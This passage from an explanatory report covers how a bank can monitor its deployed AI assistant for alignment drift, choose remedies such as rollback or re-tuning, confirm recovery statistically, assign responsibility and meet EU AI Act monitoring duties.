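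*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, describes the same conflict more generally. It cites a warning that timestamps and details in an incident report could help others identify a user. It also notes that companies may be unable to share logs because of privacy commitments to their business customers.

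The bank can ask customers who report a bad reply for permission to read that conversation. This sample will be skewed. Participants in NIST's workshops warned that people may ignore feedback requests unless they are unhappy. For other conversations, an automated classifier could report only counts by topic, server or version. Staff could then write artificial messages of the kind the assistant handles badly and check whether it fails on them too. If that doesn't work, a few named employees could read a limited sample while the bank records each access.

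The bank should settle these rules before an alarm occurs. It should also store the version, prompt, time and route separately from the text of each conversation, because engineers can often trace a fault from those details without reading what the customer wrote.

### Choosing a remedy

The bank can protect customers before it finishes its diagnosis. If the assistant is failing fraud victims, the bank can send their messages to human staff at once. OpenAI similarly edited GPT-4o's system prompt before it began the rollback.

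| Cause | Response | What the response can break | Evidence of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version or setting | Roll back | Later fixes disappear and old faults return | Probes for all preferences return to their earlier scores |
| Line in the system prompt | Remove or reword it | The behaviour that the line was meant to produce | Probes improve for the damaged preference and hold for the others |
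| Serving fault | Fix the routing, precision or software | Speed and cost, or another fault that the old code was hiding | Probes pass on every route and type of server |
| New topics | Collect comparisons on them and re-tune | Behaviour on old topics | New held-out probes improve and old ones hold |
| Changed judge | Restore or recalibrate the judge | Comparability with earlier scores | The judge agrees with fresh human grades |
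| Changed preferences | Revise the guidelines openly | Comparability, and agreements based on the old guidelines | Reviewers apply the new guideline consistently and the assistant meets it |

Anthropic's posts give examples of rollbacks, prompt edits and serving fixes. The advice on the other responses is based on experiments and reasoning rather than incidents.

Without the 60-word line, the bank's assistant would correct more false premises, but its replies might be longer. The bank could reword the line to exempt corrections and warnings, then test both the length of replies and how often they correct false premises. A rollback can bring back the problem that the change was meant to fix. When Anthropic restored higher reasoning effort, it accepted the longer waits that it had been trying to reduce. A rollback may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

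Re-tuning is slower and riskier. For overdrafts, the bank would collect pairs in which one reply corrects the customer's mistake and the other doesn't, add comparisons on its usual topics, and keep some of both for testing. Elcock and colleagues found, as did Kaplan, that fine-tuning can shift unrelated behaviour, so the bank would have to rerun all its probes, including those for subjects it didn't train on. An API customer may be unable to re-tune the model and have to improve the instructions or documents instead.

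Recalibrating the judge can hide a real loss if staff adjust the rubric until the alarm stops. They should adjust it only to match human grades, then check the result against a separate set of human grades. The assistant should stay unchanged during recalibration. If reviewers have merely become stricter, re-anchoring their ratings is enough.

If people now want something different, the bank should record the old guideline, the new one, the reason for the change and who approved it. Otherwise a team could lower the standard to end an alarm and call the result an improvement. The bank should also grade replies under both guidelines for a few months to show how much of any change in the score comes from the new guideline.

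### Confirming recovery

A higher score after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Alarms tend to go off when a score is unusually low by chance, so the next sample will often score higher whatever the bank does. To check the repair, the bank should grade new replies and leave out the ones that triggered the alarm.

Without the 60-word line, the assistant scores 90.5 percent on the 400 probes, half a point below its release score. If 8 percent of the probes have changed grade, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the remaining loss could plausibly be as much as 2.8 points, more than the 2 points the bank tolerates. The bank therefore expands the set to 1,250 probes and runs them on both the release-day set-up and the repaired one. The measured loss is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.8, so the true loss is plausibly no more than about 1.6 points, and the bank can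 close the alarm for this cause.

Live adherence still won't return to 90 percent. With 60 percent of false-premise messages now about overdrafts, the bank should expect 0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 94 = 88 percent. If it kept 90 as its target, it might keep editing a prompt that is already repaired instead of improving its replies about overdrafts.

### Records and responsibility

The NIST report shows that many organisations haven't decided who would do this work. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It groups monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Alignment drift falls mainly under functionality, which covers whether a system still works as intended, but the report discusses sycophancy under human factors.

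For functionality, Rao and colleagues list gaps and barriers in detecting drift, setting baselines and thresholds, finding reliable correct answers for comparison, and tracking performance over long periods. They also describe logs scattered across a system, a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and human review that can't keep up with rapid rollouts. Participants asked who is responsible for fixing incidents and who can act on monitoring results.

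The report collects experts' views and published work but doesn't test solutions. Its literature review stops at June 2025, so it doesn't assess newer methods for detecting drift. Still, its questions about responsibility are useful. The bank should name one person who can roll back the assistant, another who can change the judge, and a third who can approve new guidelines. For each alarm, it should keep the four readings, the relevant log entries, the decision and the evidence of recovery.

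### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor those systems. The Act's definition of a provider includes a firm that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 72*). A bank can therefore be a provider even if it builds its assistant on another company's model.

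Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks, have a written monitoring plan, and collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's lifetime (*Article 72*, AI Act Service Desk, European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026). The purpose is to check that these systems still comply with the Act's requirements, which address risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. The bank's adherence rates could contribute to this, but Article 72 doesn't require a firm to monitor its own tuned preferences as such.

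*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones the rules that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems connected with regulated products under Annex I. The postponement doesn't name Article 72, so on a literal reading that article has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the same interpretation for providers under Annex I, Section A. In practice, Article 72 requires little of providers until the requirements it refers to apply.

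The amended Act generally applies to systems in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider planning to re-tune an older high-risk system should therefore get legal advice on whether the re-tuning counts as a significant change.

The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. The previous text required a binding act containing a template by 2 February 2026. Using the new template will be voluntary, according to the amending law's introductory text, but the plan remains compulsory. Financial institutions with high-risk systems under point 5 of Annex III may build the monitoring into their existing arrangements under financial services law if the protection is equivalent.

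Whether any of this binds the bank depends on what its assistant does. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists employment and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III. An assistant that helps decide who gets a loan could well be covered, but one that only explains fees probably isn't.

Firms that use a high-risk system have separate duties under Article 26, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same starting dates of December 2027 and August 2028. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists duties including monitoring the system's operation, informing the provider of risks and keeping logs for at least six months. The bank should keep its release-day probe replies, grades and settings for as long as the assistant is in use, because six months of logs wouldn't let it compare today's assistant with one released two years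 ago.
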